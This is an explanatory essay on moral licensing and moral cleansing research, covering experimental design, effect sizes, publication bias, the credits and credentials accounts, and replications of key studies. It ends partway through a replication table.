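# Moral licensing and symbolic gestures that take the place of costly moral action

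## The question and how it is studied

Moral licensing is the claim, from social psychology, that doing something good makes people behave less well afterwards. Moral cleansing is the companion claim that people who feel guilty try to restore their moral standing, sometimes through an act that repairs nothing. Both bear on an old suspicion that people who make an easy gesture, such as signing a petition, wearing a charity wristband, posting, apologising or voicing alarm, excuse themselves from doing something harder. The same suspicion can apply to employees of an AI company who warn about the technology in public and go on building it.

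Suppose someone signs a petition to save the local library, but declines a week later when the organisers ask her to spend a Saturday canvassing for it. Signing may have reduced her help by making her feel that she had done her part. Alternatively, she might never have canvassed for a library, whether or not she had signed. Or the two acts may be unrelated, and she works on Saturdays. Only the first case is substitution, meaning that she would have done the costly act if she had not made the gesture.

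In either case, an onlooker sees someone sign the petition and then refuse to canvass. But the organisers should care which case it is. If signing makes people less willing to canvass, the petition is hurting the library. If the signer would have stayed at home anyway, dropping the petition would only lose the library a name. The cases differ in what she would have done without the petition, which nobody can observe but experiments can approximate.

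### Licensing, cleansing and consistency

With two acts in sequence, each of them good or bad, there are four possible patterns.

| | Second act good | Second act bad |
|---|---|---|
| **First act good** | Consistency (positive) | Licensing |
| **First act bad** | Cleansing | Consistency (negative) |

"Bad" in the right-hand column covers both wrongdoing, such as cheating or stealing, and doing less good, such as giving less to charity. Both columns are relative to what the person would otherwise have done. Someone who falsifies her expenses every month is not showing moral licensing when she does it after helping a neighbour. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) include this comparison in their definition in *Moral self-licensing*, where past good deeds free people to engage in behaviours "that they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral".

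*Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* gives everyday examples of licensing and cleansing. In licensing, someone who buys an electric car may feel less obliged to be green in other ways. In cleansing, people who think about their own past wrongs become more likely to give to charity. Many psychologists call cleansing "compensation" when the second act is a good deed. When the second act only relieves the guilt, as washing or confessing might, the term is "symbolic cleansing".

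Licensing is a broader idea than substitution. If a shopper buys organic food and then cheats in an unrelated game, that would count as licensing, even though the shopper hasn't given up any costly act for the environment. Evidence for licensing in general is therefore only indirect evidence that gestures displace costly acts for the same cause.

Moral licensing is a slightly odd finding. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) point out in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* that several well-established theories predict the opposite. Self-perception theory, for example, holds that people infer what they are like from what they have just done, so a good deed should lead to more good deeds. Defenders of licensing propose two mechanisms: good deeds build up moral credit that people can later draw on, or they change how a later act looks.

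### The two-step experiment

Nearly all the laboratory evidence comes from one basic design. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups. One group does something good, or recalls or imagines doing so, and a control group does the same with a morally neutral act. Everyone then gets the same opportunity to behave well or badly, and the researchers compare how the groups behave.

Random assignment matters because people who sign petitions probably care more about the cause to begin with than people who don't. Comparing signers with non-signers would therefore mix up the effect of signing with differences that already existed between the two groups.

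In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, for example, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) reran a well-known earlier procedure. Participants believed that they were in a study of handwriting. They copied out nine words, four times each, and then used those words in a short story about themselves. Depending on the group, the words named good traits, bad traits or nothing moral. After some filler questions, the researchers asked, as if in passing, whether participants would like to pledge money to a good cause, and suggested amounts from nothing to €10. The pledge was the second act, and the handwriting cover story was meant to keep participants from guessing that it was connected to the writing task.

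Studies in this field often use a first act, such as writing a flattering story about oneself, that is quite different from a real gesture like signing a petition. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies, pooled 217 comparisons between a good first act and a control. Participants actually did something good in only 75 of them. In 93, the first act was hypothetical, a category that includes writing about one's own good traits, and in 45, participants recalled a past act. The other four mixed these types or did not fit any of them. Nearly half of the second acts were also hypothetical.

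Ferguson and colleagues also left out any study that measured the second act in a later session, because participants could have done other good or bad things in between. That is sensible, but it means that their averages describe only what people do within a single sitting. These experiments can't show whether a gesture affects what somebody does months later.

Experiments also can't show exactly how many people substitute a symbolic gesture for a costly act, because they compare group averages. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in the control group volunteer, but only 20 of 100 do so when researchers first ask them to sign a petition. The petition then deterred at least ten people in a hundred, but it may have deterred fifteen and encouraged five others who would not otherwise have volunteered. Similarly, if both groups volunteer at the same rate, the petition may have affected nobody, or it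 may have deterred ten people and encouraged ten others.

### Why the control group has to be neutral

Some licensing studies compare people who recall a good deed with people who recall a bad one, and have no neutral group. It looks like a stronger test, since the contrast is sharper. In fact it makes the result impossible to interpret. Here are three invented sets of average donations:

| | After recalling a good deed | After recalling something neutral | After recalling a bad deed |
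|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing only | $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cleansing only | $5.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| Consistency and cleansing | $5.50 | $5.00 | $6.50 |

In every row, people give a dollar less after a good deed than after a bad one. A researcher who has only the two outer columns cannot tell whether good deeds made people less generous or bad deeds made them more generous. In the bottom row, the good deed made people more generous than they would otherwise have been, but a researcher comparing only the outer columns would still report licensing.

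In the third and largest experiment in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, with 940 American participants, those who wrote about their bad traits offered more money than those who wrote about their good traits, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Without a neutral group, this would have looked like a successful replication of moral licensing. But the people who wrote about their good traits gave about as much as the neutral group, so any effect on donations came from writing about bad traits.

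Donnelly's *Moral Licensing* (2024), which describes a project to rerun a selection of licensing experiments, uses a definition from the psychologists Mullen and Monin that requires the good first act to produce worse behaviour than "a neutral baseline condition". Ferguson and colleagues excluded comparisons between good and bad acts. Studies of cleansing, in which a bad act leads to better behaviour, also need a neutral baseline. In *Why Does the "Sinner" Act Prosocially?*, 180 Chinese adults recalled their own immoral acts and another 180 recalled their own neutral acts. With a baseline, one experiment can test both ideas. In *Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, some children helped a puppet in a game, and each child was then left alone with a chance to cheat. Licensing predicts that the children who helped will cheat more than the baseline rate, and cleansing predicts that those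 who did not help will cheat less.

If guilt makes people behave better, studies with a bad-deed control should show a bigger gap than studies with a neutral one, because they add this cleansing effect to the licensing effect. Blanken and colleagues looked for that difference in 91 comparisons and were surprised to find practically none. They suggested that cleansing may be weaker than early studies implied, or that people who struggle to remember doing anything bad may conclude that they must be rather good. So the choice of control group may not have distorted the overall average much, though any single study without a neutral baseline remains ambiguous.

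### Effect size and power

One experiment measures euros, another counts wrong answers that people claimed to have got right. To compare them, researchers express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. The result is the effect size, d:

d = (control group's average − good-deed group's average) ÷ standard deviation

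Suppose the control group gives $5.00 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.00, so that roughly two thirds of people give between $3 and $7. The good-deed group gives $4.40 on average. The difference is $0.60, or 0.3 standard deviations. The groups overlap heavily: if one person is picked at random from each, the person from the control group will have given more about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the good deed had no effect. An effect of this size could matter to a charity with a million donors, but knowing about it would barely help explain why one particular donor gave less.

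In licensing research, a positive effect size usually indicates licensing and a negative one indicates consistency. Some papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples and is interpreted the same way. Blanken and colleagues put the average moral licensing effect at 0.31, before adjusting for missing studies, and the typical effect in social psychology at about 0.43.

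Detecting a small effect requires a large sample. Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. Blanken and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs 165 people in each group to reach that power for a d of 0.31. The studies they reviewed had an average power of 28%, so if the effect is real and of that size, a typical study would miss it nearly three times out of four. Samples do not seem to have been much larger in the bigger collection of studies reviewed by Ferguson and colleagues, where the median comparison involved 84 people in total.

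Low power also means that the studies that do find a significant effect tend to overstate it. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in twenty. With fifteen people per group, the observed d must be about 0.75 or higher to reach significance. So if the true effect is 0.3, any study of that size that finds significant licensing has overstated it at least twofold. The experiments that *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* set out to repeat had 14 to 17 people per group, and the 95% confidence interval around one of their effects (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) ran from −0.11 to 1.35.

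### Publication bias

If journals prefer significant results and researchers don't publish the others, the published record will consist largely of overestimates of the effect, a problem called publication bias. One way to look for it is a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its precision. Large studies should cluster near the true value, and small ones should scatter widely on both sides of it. If small studies with low or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided, and those studies probably went unpublished. Blanken and colleagues found this pattern among 57 published licensing comparisons and estimated that 21 were missing.

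They also collected 34 unpublished comparisons, 20 of them from their own experiments. The average effect was 0.43 in the published work and 0.11 in the unpublished work. Part of this large gap could reflect one laboratory's methods, but the funnel plot, which used only published studies, also suggests publication bias. The replication record bears on how much of the effect remains after allowing for that bias.

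### Bayes factors and registered reports

When an ordinary significance test finds no effect, the effect may be absent or the study may have been too small to detect it, and the test does not distinguish the two. A Bayes factor distinguishes them better. It is the ratio of how probable the data are if there is an effect to how probable they are if there is none, or the inverse. In *Turning the hands of time again*, a replication of an experiment unrelated to morality, the data were 10.76 times more likely if there was no effect, which is positive evidence against an effect.

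*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis, reports a Bayes factor of 9.14 in favour of licensing among studies in which somebody explicitly watched the participants. To update on this result, a reader multiplies their prior odds that the effect exists in those conditions by 9.14. A reader who started at even odds should now think the effect about 90% likely, and a sceptic who started at 10% should now think it about 50% likely.

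The last tool, preregistration, limits researchers' freedom to try several analyses and report the one that worked. Researchers record a study's design and planned analysis before collecting the data. This separates planned tests from ideas formed after seeing the results, as the replication paper *On the automatic link between affect and tendencies to approach and avoid* explains. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study before the results are known, so a null result is as easy to publish as a striking one. Licensing research has at least one registered report, *Licensing via Credentials*, which repeats the experiment that started the field.

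Preregistered replications tend to have disappointing results. *A Bayesian bird's eye view* (Marsman, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed a journal issue of such replications, which covered important findings in social psychology. Of 44 estimates for which theory predicted a direction, three were clearly on the predicted side of zero.

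## Moral licensing: credits and credentials

Psychologists propose two mechanisms for moral licensing. On the moral credits account, good deeds build up a balance, and people feel they have earned the right to spend it on acts they still consider wrong. On the moral credentials account, people take a good deed as evidence that they aren't the kind of person who does wrong, so a later act no longer seems wrong to them.

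*Licensing via Credentials* compares credits to carbon offsets. A traveller who buys an offset may cancel out her flight on paper, but the plane pollutes just as much. To illustrate credentials, it uses an example from the psychologist Dutton, who studied restaurants with dress codes. Staff were more likely to turn away a badly dressed Black couple if they had already turned away a White couple for the same reason. Refusing the White couple helped nobody, so it can hardly have earned the staff credit. But it was evidence that they were enforcing a rule, which made the second refusal look less like racism.

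### What each account predicts

| | Moral credits | Moral credentials |
|---|---|---|
| How does the person see the later act? | As wrong, but paid for | As not wrong |
| Can the licence cover a blatant wrong? | Yes, if the balance is large enough | No |
| Can it cover an act in an unrelated domain? | Yes | Hardly |
| Does it run out? | Yes, with use | Not through use alone |
| How does the person feel about herself afterwards? | Worse | The same |

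Credentials work by making an innocent explanation of an ambiguous act more believable. If an employer fires a Black employee, the reason may be racism or her poor work, and a record of treating Black colleagues fairly makes the second explanation more believable. If he announces that Black people make bad employees, racism is the only explanation left, and his record can't help him. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, even expected that an earlier fair act would hold people back if the later one were unmistakably prejudiced. Credits work without this ambiguity. The psychologist Daniel Effron, in Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad*, says that when people draw on credits, their bad deeds "don't have to be rationalizable".

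The prediction about domains follows from the same difference. Fair hiring works as a credential because it is evidence about whether someone is a racist, but it has no bearing on whether padding an expenses claim is theft. Credits, like money, can be earned in one domain and spent in another.

Credits also run out as people use them, whereas relying on a credential doesn't use it up. Merritt and colleagues conclude that credentials could cover any number of doubtful acts, provided the person's record can explain each of them. In practice there is probably a limit, because the acts themselves become part of the record. An employer who has passed over ten Black applicants in a row no longer has a reassuring one. So a licence that wears off did not necessarily consist of credits. A better test is to ask people whether they think what they did was wrong. Researchers could also measure how people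 feel about themselves. In *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*, Reimers, Lasarov and Hoffmann (2022) explain that a person's moral self-image rises and falls with credits but stays the same with credentials.

Merritt and colleagues don't think researchers should try to choose one account as the true one. They expect credentials to explain most licensing when both acts belong to the same domain, and credits to explain most of it when they don't.

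### Monin and Miller: rejecting sexism, then preferring a man

Monin and Miller proposed credentials to explain the results of their experiments, which started the field. The 200 Princeton students in Study 1 completed an anonymous two-page survey. One group judged whether five crude statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for example that most women are not really smart. Another group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject outright. A third group saw no statements. All three groups then imagined managing a small cement company and needing someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant it suited men much better.

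Students who read about "most women" rejected 4.15 of the five statements on average, compared with 2.49 in the "some women" group. Men in the "most" group then leaned further towards a man for the cement job, averaging 5.1, against 4.4 in the "some" group and 4.6 among men who had seen no statements. *Licensing via Credentials* reports a difference between the two statement groups of d = 0.87 for men but only 0.10 for women. Monin and Miller hadn't predicted a difference between the sexes. They suggested that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them, and some women had complained. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

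Monin and Miller tested whether reading sexist statements had put the men in a sexist frame of mind. They asked another 39 men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without judging them right or wrong. The wording of the statements made no difference to these men's preferences, so the earlier effect seems to have come from the chance to reject the statements.

Study 2 replaced the statements with a decision, asking 132 students to choose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. One applicant was clearly the best, with the highest grades and a degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a White woman for some students, a Black man for others, and a White man for the control group. The other four were always White men. The students then answered either the cement question or a similar one about a small-town police force, where a Black officer had recently resigned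 over his colleagues' hostility. Students whose best applicant was a woman or a Black man then favored a man (in the cement question) or a White person (in the police question) more strongly, with an average of 4.8 against 4.4 in the control group. The effect was about the same for race and sex, and this time women showed it too.

Choosing the star applicant proved very little about anyone's attitudes, because any other choice would have been foolish. Monin and Miller compare it to tokenism, in which an organization points to its few minority employees as proof that it is fair. If they are right, a gesture can license people without requiring any sacrifice, which is what critics of easy gestures fear. But the effect is modest. The students' average answer to a question about an imaginary job moved from just above "no difference" to slightly further above it.

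Merritt and colleagues describe a follow-up by Effron, Cameron and Monin that fits the credentials account quite well. Shortly before the 2008 American election, Barack Obama's supporters who had a chance to express their support were more likely to say that the police job suited a White officer. Endorsing John Kerry, a White Democrat, had no such effect. Supporting Obama, unlike supporting Kerry, is some evidence about a person's attitude to race. The comparison isn't decisive, because endorsing Kerry may not have felt like a good deed, in which case it would have earned no credits either.

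### Self-worth, green shopping and cheating

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin had an explanation closer to credits. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), they proposed that people balance their sense of moral worth against the cost of helping others. People who already feel good about themselves have less reason to pay that cost, and people whose self-image has taken a knock pay it to recover. Sachdeva and her co-authors tested this with the handwriting task, in which students wrote about themselves using good, bad or neutral words. Yong (2009), in *Our moral thermostat*, gives the results:

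| | Good traits | Neutral words | Bad traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (46 students): average donation | $1.07 | $2.71 | $5.30 |
| Experiment 2 (39 students): average donation after writing about oneself | $1.11 | no neutral group | $5.56 |
| Experiment 3 (46 students): share of the time they would run pollution filters | 56% | 67% | 73% |

In the third experiment, students played factory managers. Other managers had agreed to run costly filters 60% of the time, and the students decided how often to run their own.

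In the best-known result, people who wrote about their good traits gave a fifth as much as people who wrote about their bad traits. They gave about two fifths as much as the neutral group. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* puts the licensing effect relative to the neutral group at d = 0.62 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the third. Both effects are sizeable, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. The second experiment can't separate licensing from cleansing. However, some of its students wrote about another person, and whether they used kind or unkind words made no significant difference to their donations. So using such words was probably not enough by itself to change how much people gave.

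These students may not have been spending credits. In the factory experiment, those who had written about their good traits were more likely to think that profits outweighed environmental concerns, so they may have seen nothing wrong with what they did rather than knowingly doing wrong.

Mazar and Zhong's 2010 experiments are better evidence for credits, because the later acts included plain dishonesty and were unrelated to the earlier ones. Participants shopped in an online store that sold either green or conventional products. In one experiment, which the reference entry *Licensing effect* summarizes, the green shoppers shared less money in a dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum with another. In another, they lied more about how they had done on a task and took more money from an envelope than they had earned. Merritt and colleagues add that looking at a mostly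 green selection without choosing anything did not have the same effect.

Buying an energy-efficient light bulb is no evidence that taking someone's money is honest, so it is hard to see how credentials could explain the cheating. But Merritt and colleagues thought that either credits or credentials could explain most of the data available in 2010. Larger replications of the original experiments have since found mostly weak effects or none.

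### Good deeds that are planned, staged or someone else's

Some researchers claim that people can license themselves with good deeds they haven't done. Khan and Dhar paid participants $2 and asked some of them to imagine agreeing to help another student for a few hours. Those participants then donated less of their payment to charity than the control group did. In a later study, Khan and Dhar offered people a free film from a list of highbrow and lowbrow titles. People picked a lowbrow film more often if they expected to choose again from the same list a week later, presumably because they meant to watch a highbrow one next time.

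On the credits account, these people were using moral credit that they intended to earn later. The credentials account can also explain their behaviour, if people treat a good intention as evidence of their character. Merritt and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do this, and that they consider their own intentions more revealing than their behaviour.

Another example in Merritt and colleagues' review is less convincing. Tanner and Carlson asked some people how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world, and then how likely they were to do so in reality. These people gave much lower real-world estimates than people asked only about the real world. Merritt and colleagues interpret this to mean that answering the ideal-world question gave people licence to aim lower. But people asked only about the real world gave roughly the same answers as others gave about an ideal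 world, so the ideal-world question may have made people more honest about their intentions without changing how much blood they would give.

People may also collect credentials before they need them. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that participants tried to look less racist when they expected to do something that might appear racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate. In one such experiment, described in the 2010 review, participants saw a Black and a White applicant and knew they would have to choose between them the next day. They first judged whether five ambiguous incidents were racist, such as a police officer stopping a Black man who matched a suspect's description. They called more incidents racist when the White applicant was better qualified.

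If someone has already decided to do something morally doubtful and makes an easy gesture as cover, the gesture didn't cause the decision. Taking the gesture away would change her conduct only if she wouldn't have dared to go ahead without it.

Some evidence also supports vicarious licensing, in which members of a group feel freer to misbehave because other members have behaved well. Monin and Miller anticipated something similar when they suggested that a person might acquire credentials from having a civil rights activist for a mother. The credits model explains this awkwardly, since people would be using credit that someone else earned. The credentials model is a little more plausible here, because a group's good behavior is evidence, though weak evidence, of each member's character.

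### Self-image and reputation

Whether a licence consists of credits or credentials, people may excuse themselves because their self-image is secure, or they may expect others to excuse them. An anonymous donation can license as well as a charity wristband if self-image is what counts, but a licence based on reputation requires the people who see the later act to know about the good deed.

Monin and Miller tested this in Study 3, where 30 students in three groups answered both the consulting and police questions. In two groups, the star applicant was Black. One of these groups had the same experimenter for both questions. In the other, a second experimenter asked to use the remaining time for his own questionnaire, which contained the police question, and the students believed he would never see their earlier choice. The control group had a White star applicant and a single experimenter.

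The licence persisted when the second experimenter took over, which it should not have done if it depended on reputation alone. The average preference for a White officer was 4.8 with two experimenters and 4.9 with one, compared with 4.2 in the control group. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly through self-image. But with about ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between using one experimenter and using two.

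In a further sample of 191 students, Monin and Miller looked at why people avoid prejudice. Some do so mainly because of their own values, and others mainly because of what people might think. If reputation were driving the effect, it should have been stronger among students who cared more about other people's opinions, but there was no sign of that. Khan and Dhar's work also points to self-image. People who had imagined helping rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and this change statistically accounted for their greater willingness to choose a luxury such as designer jeans over something practical.

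None of this rules out reputation as an explanation for licensing. Merritt and colleagues point out that people who are alone may still imagine how others would react if they knew. Later evidence that licensing is stronger when somebody is watching suggests that reputation matters more than these early studies implied.

People can also misjudge the audience they count on. In a study by Czopp, a White speaker made a potentially offensive claim about African Americans, with or without first saying "I'm not racist or anything, but". White participants thought him marginally less racist when he added the disclaimer, whereas Black participants thought him more racist.

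### A fair manager makes a doubtful hire

Suppose a manager has hired fairly for years and has promoted several women. He now has to fill a sales job, and he picks a man over a woman whose CV is slightly better. He says that the man seemed more confident. If this is moral licensing, he would have chosen the woman had he not had such a good record, and there are four ways in which the record could have made the difference:

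| | Excusing himself | Expecting others to excuse him |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits** | "She deserved it, but I've done plenty for women." | "They'll think it's unfair, but they'll let it go." |
| **Credentials** | "I'm not sexist, so I must have picked him on merit." | "They know I'm not sexist, so they'll assume I picked him on merit." |

His choice looks the same in all four cases, but his behaviour afterwards would differ. If he were drawing on credits, he would admit in an honest moment that the woman should have got the job, and he might be stricter with himself next time. If he were drawing on credentials, he would sincerely defend the decision and might well make a similar one. If he were relying on his reputation, he would become more careful after moving to a company where nobody knew his record.

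The ambiguity of the hire and the kind of record he has both point to credentials. Some experimental evidence supports that reading, though it concerns how observers judge such people, not how they judge themselves. Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, found that good deeds made observers more forgiving of an ambiguous act, whether or not the two were in the same domain. But only good deeds in the same domain did so by changing how observers interpreted the act, which is how credentials, unlike credits, would work.

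The result was different when the wrong was blatant. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which an executive had promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. Some participants read that he had suggested African Americans make poor managers. His earlier efforts to recruit minorities did not excuse him in their eyes, because those efforts made him look like a hypocrite. Likewise, if our manager said that women can't sell, his record of promoting women probably wouldn't help him, but a record of charity work might.

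The manager's record could also have made him more careful. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, a later review, concludes that people are more likely to license themselves when they think concretely about what they have done, and more likely to stay consistent when they think about how it reflects their values. "I've promoted six women" would then be a riskier thought for him than "I believe in fair hiring". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, since the review found almost no study that showed both effects.

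Finally, perhaps the man really was better suited to the job, and without his own record, the manager would have chosen the woman for fear of looking sexist. Monin and Miller acknowledge this possibility. In their view, credentials make people more comfortable saying what they already think, rather than making anybody want to favor men. This helps bigots, but it also helps fair-minded people who worry about being misunderstood. If the manager's record freed him to make the better choice, he did not behave worse because of it, so strictly speaking this was not moral licensing. Monin and Miller's experiments would still have counted it as licensing, because they measured only how far people leaned towards a man or a White person. Neither the cement question nor the police question included actual applicants, so there was no way to check whether that preference was unfair.

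## How well moral licensing has replicated

Moral credits and moral credentials are rival explanations of moral licensing, but the effect itself is in doubt. Researchers who pool the experiments find a modest effect, which shrinks a great deal once they correct for publication bias. Attempts to repeat the experiments with larger samples have usually produced little or no effect.

### Pooled results and publication bias

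The 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons, covering 7,397 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Two years later, Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch combined 106 comparisons and found an average of 0.32. The second figure is a weak check on the first because both are based on largely the same experiments.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch thought their result was safe from publication bias because they calculated that it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make the average effect statistically insignificant. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, point out a flaw in this method, which assumes that the missing studies average zero. If licensing doesn't exist, the effects in all experiments, published and unpublished, average zero. When journals select the positive results, the unpublished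 ones must average less than zero, so far fewer of them would be enough to cancel the published effect.

Kuper and Bott also checked the data behind both meta-analyses and found some errors. The later dataset included one experiment on green shopping and cheating twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5 instead of about 0.5. The original paper had labelled its standard errors as standard deviations, and dividing by the much smaller number inflated the result. In both datasets, the three failed replications by Blanken's group had the wrong sign. Some participants were also counted more than once because they supplied several outcomes or served as controls for two comparisons. After these corrections, Kuper and Bott had 76 independent comparisons with an average effect of 0.27.

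They then corrected for publication bias in two ways, and the answers were −0.05 and 0.18.

The first method, PET-PEESE, fits a line through the studies, with each study's effect on one axis and its standard error (its imprecision) on the other. Without publication bias, small and large studies should have the same average, so the line should be flat. In the licensing data it slopes:

predicted effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error

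An experiment with 15 people per group has a standard error of about 0.37, so the line predicts an effect of about 0.45. With 165 people per group, the standard error is about 0.11 and the predicted effect is 0.10. The corrected estimate is the line's value at a standard error of zero, which would correspond to an infinitely large study. This estimate is −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

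The second method, a three-parameter selection model, jointly estimates the average effect, how much the true effect varies between studies, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published. The model estimated that the average would be 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29, if every result had an equal chance of publication.

The two methods give different results because they use different signs of bias. PET-PEESE treats any tendency for small studies to show big effects as bias. Small studies can also show big effects without bias, because researchers who rightly expect a big effect need fewer participants. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened here, because nobody knew well enough which licensing studies would produce big effects, and several of the largest studies repeated small ones and found smaller effects. Still, PET-PEESE is known to overcorrect in some conditions.

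The selection model accounts only for whether a result clears the conventional threshold for significance. But licensing researchers have sometimes counted "marginally significant" results as support, or used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. When Kuper and Bott tried more lenient thresholds, the model's estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it only suggests that 0.18 is too high.

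Both methods are consistent with an effect size (d) between 0.06 and 0.16. If d is 0.1, a random person from the control group would behave better than a random person from the good-deed group about 53% of the time. People would not notice an effect that small in everyday life, and a typical licensing experiment had almost no chance of detecting it.

Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had also reported a cultural difference, with licensing in Western samples and consistency in Southeast Asian ones. When Kuper and Bott counted each participant only once, a single Southeast Asian study remained. They found larger effects in North America than in Europe, but a later, bigger meta-analysis did not.

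### Doing wrong and doing less good

The early meta-analyses also included only studies by researchers who had predicted licensing, a problem that statistical corrections can't fix. Many other experiments have the same design but come from researchers who expected consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included them all and found an average effect of 0.04 across 217 comparisons, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10.

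That average mixes literatures that tend to find opposite things. One of them, on people who agree to a small request for help and then face a larger one, reliably finds consistency. Without those studies, the average was 0.11 in the direction of licensing. The more useful result is a breakdown by what the second act was:

| Second act | Comparisons | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Something bad, such as cheating or stating a discriminatory preference | 67 | 0.25 |
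| Something good, such as donating or volunteering, outside the small-request studies | 109 | 0.03 |

So licensing appeared when researchers gave people a chance to do wrong, but the average effect was close to zero when they gave people a chance to do good. The suspicion about easy gestures concerns chances to do good, such as canvassing for the library. Even if licensing is real, there is better evidence that donating leads someone to fiddle her expenses than that it leads her to stop donating.

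As a possible explanation, Ferguson and colleagues speculate that people may have a stronger motive to look for an excuse when they are tempted to cheat. Cheating brings a gain, whereas turning down a request for help only saves some time or money.

The 0.25 estimate is shaky too. The abstract gives its 95% interval as 0.16 to 0.44, but the 0.44 is almost certainly a misprint. It makes the interval oddly lopsided around 0.25, another table in the article gives the upper limit as 0.34, and a second statistical model gave 0.24 with an interval from 0.15 to 0.33. More seriously, the effect disappeared when Ferguson and colleagues corrected for unreported studies, with estimates of −0.04 from PET-PEESE and 0.004 from the selection model. They advise other researchers to assume that the true effect is smaller than 0.25, though they don't treat either corrected figure as the true effect.

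The pooled data also give little support to the theories about when licensing should occur. If people avoid looking like hypocrites, licensing should be weakest when the second act is a blatant wrong in the same domain as the good deed. Ferguson and colleagues found an effect of 0.25 in the studies they first put in that category. But they had counted every bad second act as blatant, including the cement question, which Monin and Miller designed to be ambiguous. After they recoded the studies by whether an innocent explanation was available, only five blatant cases remained, with an average effect of 0.01. The ambiguous same-domain cases, where credentials should work best, averaged −0.06.

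It also didn't matter whether the first task focused people on what they had done or on what sort of person they were. These data therefore don't support the idea that focusing on actions leads to licensing while focusing on character leads to consistency, which is probably the best-known attempt to reconcile the two effects.

### Repeating the best-known experiments

Researchers can correct a meta-analysis for missing studies only by guessing at what is missing. A direct replication avoids this problem if the people running it commit to reporting whatever they find.

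Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues made the first attempt, using the handwriting task. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports two experiments at a Dutch university and a third online. In the first, 105 students pledged money. In the second, 150 students decided how often to run a factory's pollution filters. In the third, 940 Americans did both. The researchers found no licensing effect in any of the three.

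The first two experiments are evidence against a large effect but provide little evidence about a small one. The researchers chose the sample sizes to give a 95% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, which were about 0.6. If the true effect is 0.3, an experiment with 35 people per group has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The third experiment had over 300 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.3 about 96% of the time, so its result deserves much more weight.

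Between 44% and 56% of participants in each experiment didn't follow the instructions. Some wrote about somebody else, and others used the words in the negative (for example, "I am not a very caring person"). The licensing effect still didn't appear when these participants were excluded. Pooling the three replications with the two original experiments that had a neutral group gave an average effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

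Perhaps writing a flattering story is a poor way to make people feel that they have done good. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.01 across 22 comparisons that used such writing tasks, and 0.26 across 42 comparisons in which participants had actually done something good. Neither average is corrected for publication bias. The failure of the handwriting task therefore counts against one famous paper, but it doesn't show that real good deeds have no effect.

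The replication most favourable to licensing came from Many Labs 3, a project in which many research groups ran the same set of experiments. One of these was Monin and Miller's first study, with the statements about women and the cement question. Kuper and Bott report a sample of 3,134 people and an effect of 0.15 for the replication. The effect was similar for men and women, whereas in the original study it was 0.87 for men and 0.10 for women.

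With a sample that large, the margin of error is only about 0.07 either way, so the effect is very unlikely to be a fluke. But it is only about a sixth of the size of the original result for men, and licensing may not explain all of it. In the original study, the people who read about "some women" accepted about half of the mildly sexist statements, which could have made them more careful on the next question. If so, their caution would account for some of the difference between the two groups.

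Urban, Bahník and Kohlová repeated the green shopping experiments, which were the best evidence for moral credits, and followed the original procedure very closely in some of their replications. Participants who had chosen green products did not cheat more than the others. Kuper and Bott cite a 2017 version of the work and give a total sample of 1,274. Ferguson and colleagues cite it as a 2019 article.

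*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao and colleagues) repeated Monin and Miller's second study, the one with the star applicant. After exclusions, the sample was 932 Americans, who took part online. As in the original, just over 80% of them picked the star applicant. The next step went differently:

| Second question | Original effect (d) | Replication (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the police job better suited to a White officer? | 0.44 for both questions combined | 0.08 |
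| Is the cement job better suited to a man? | 0.44 for both questions combined | −0.38 |

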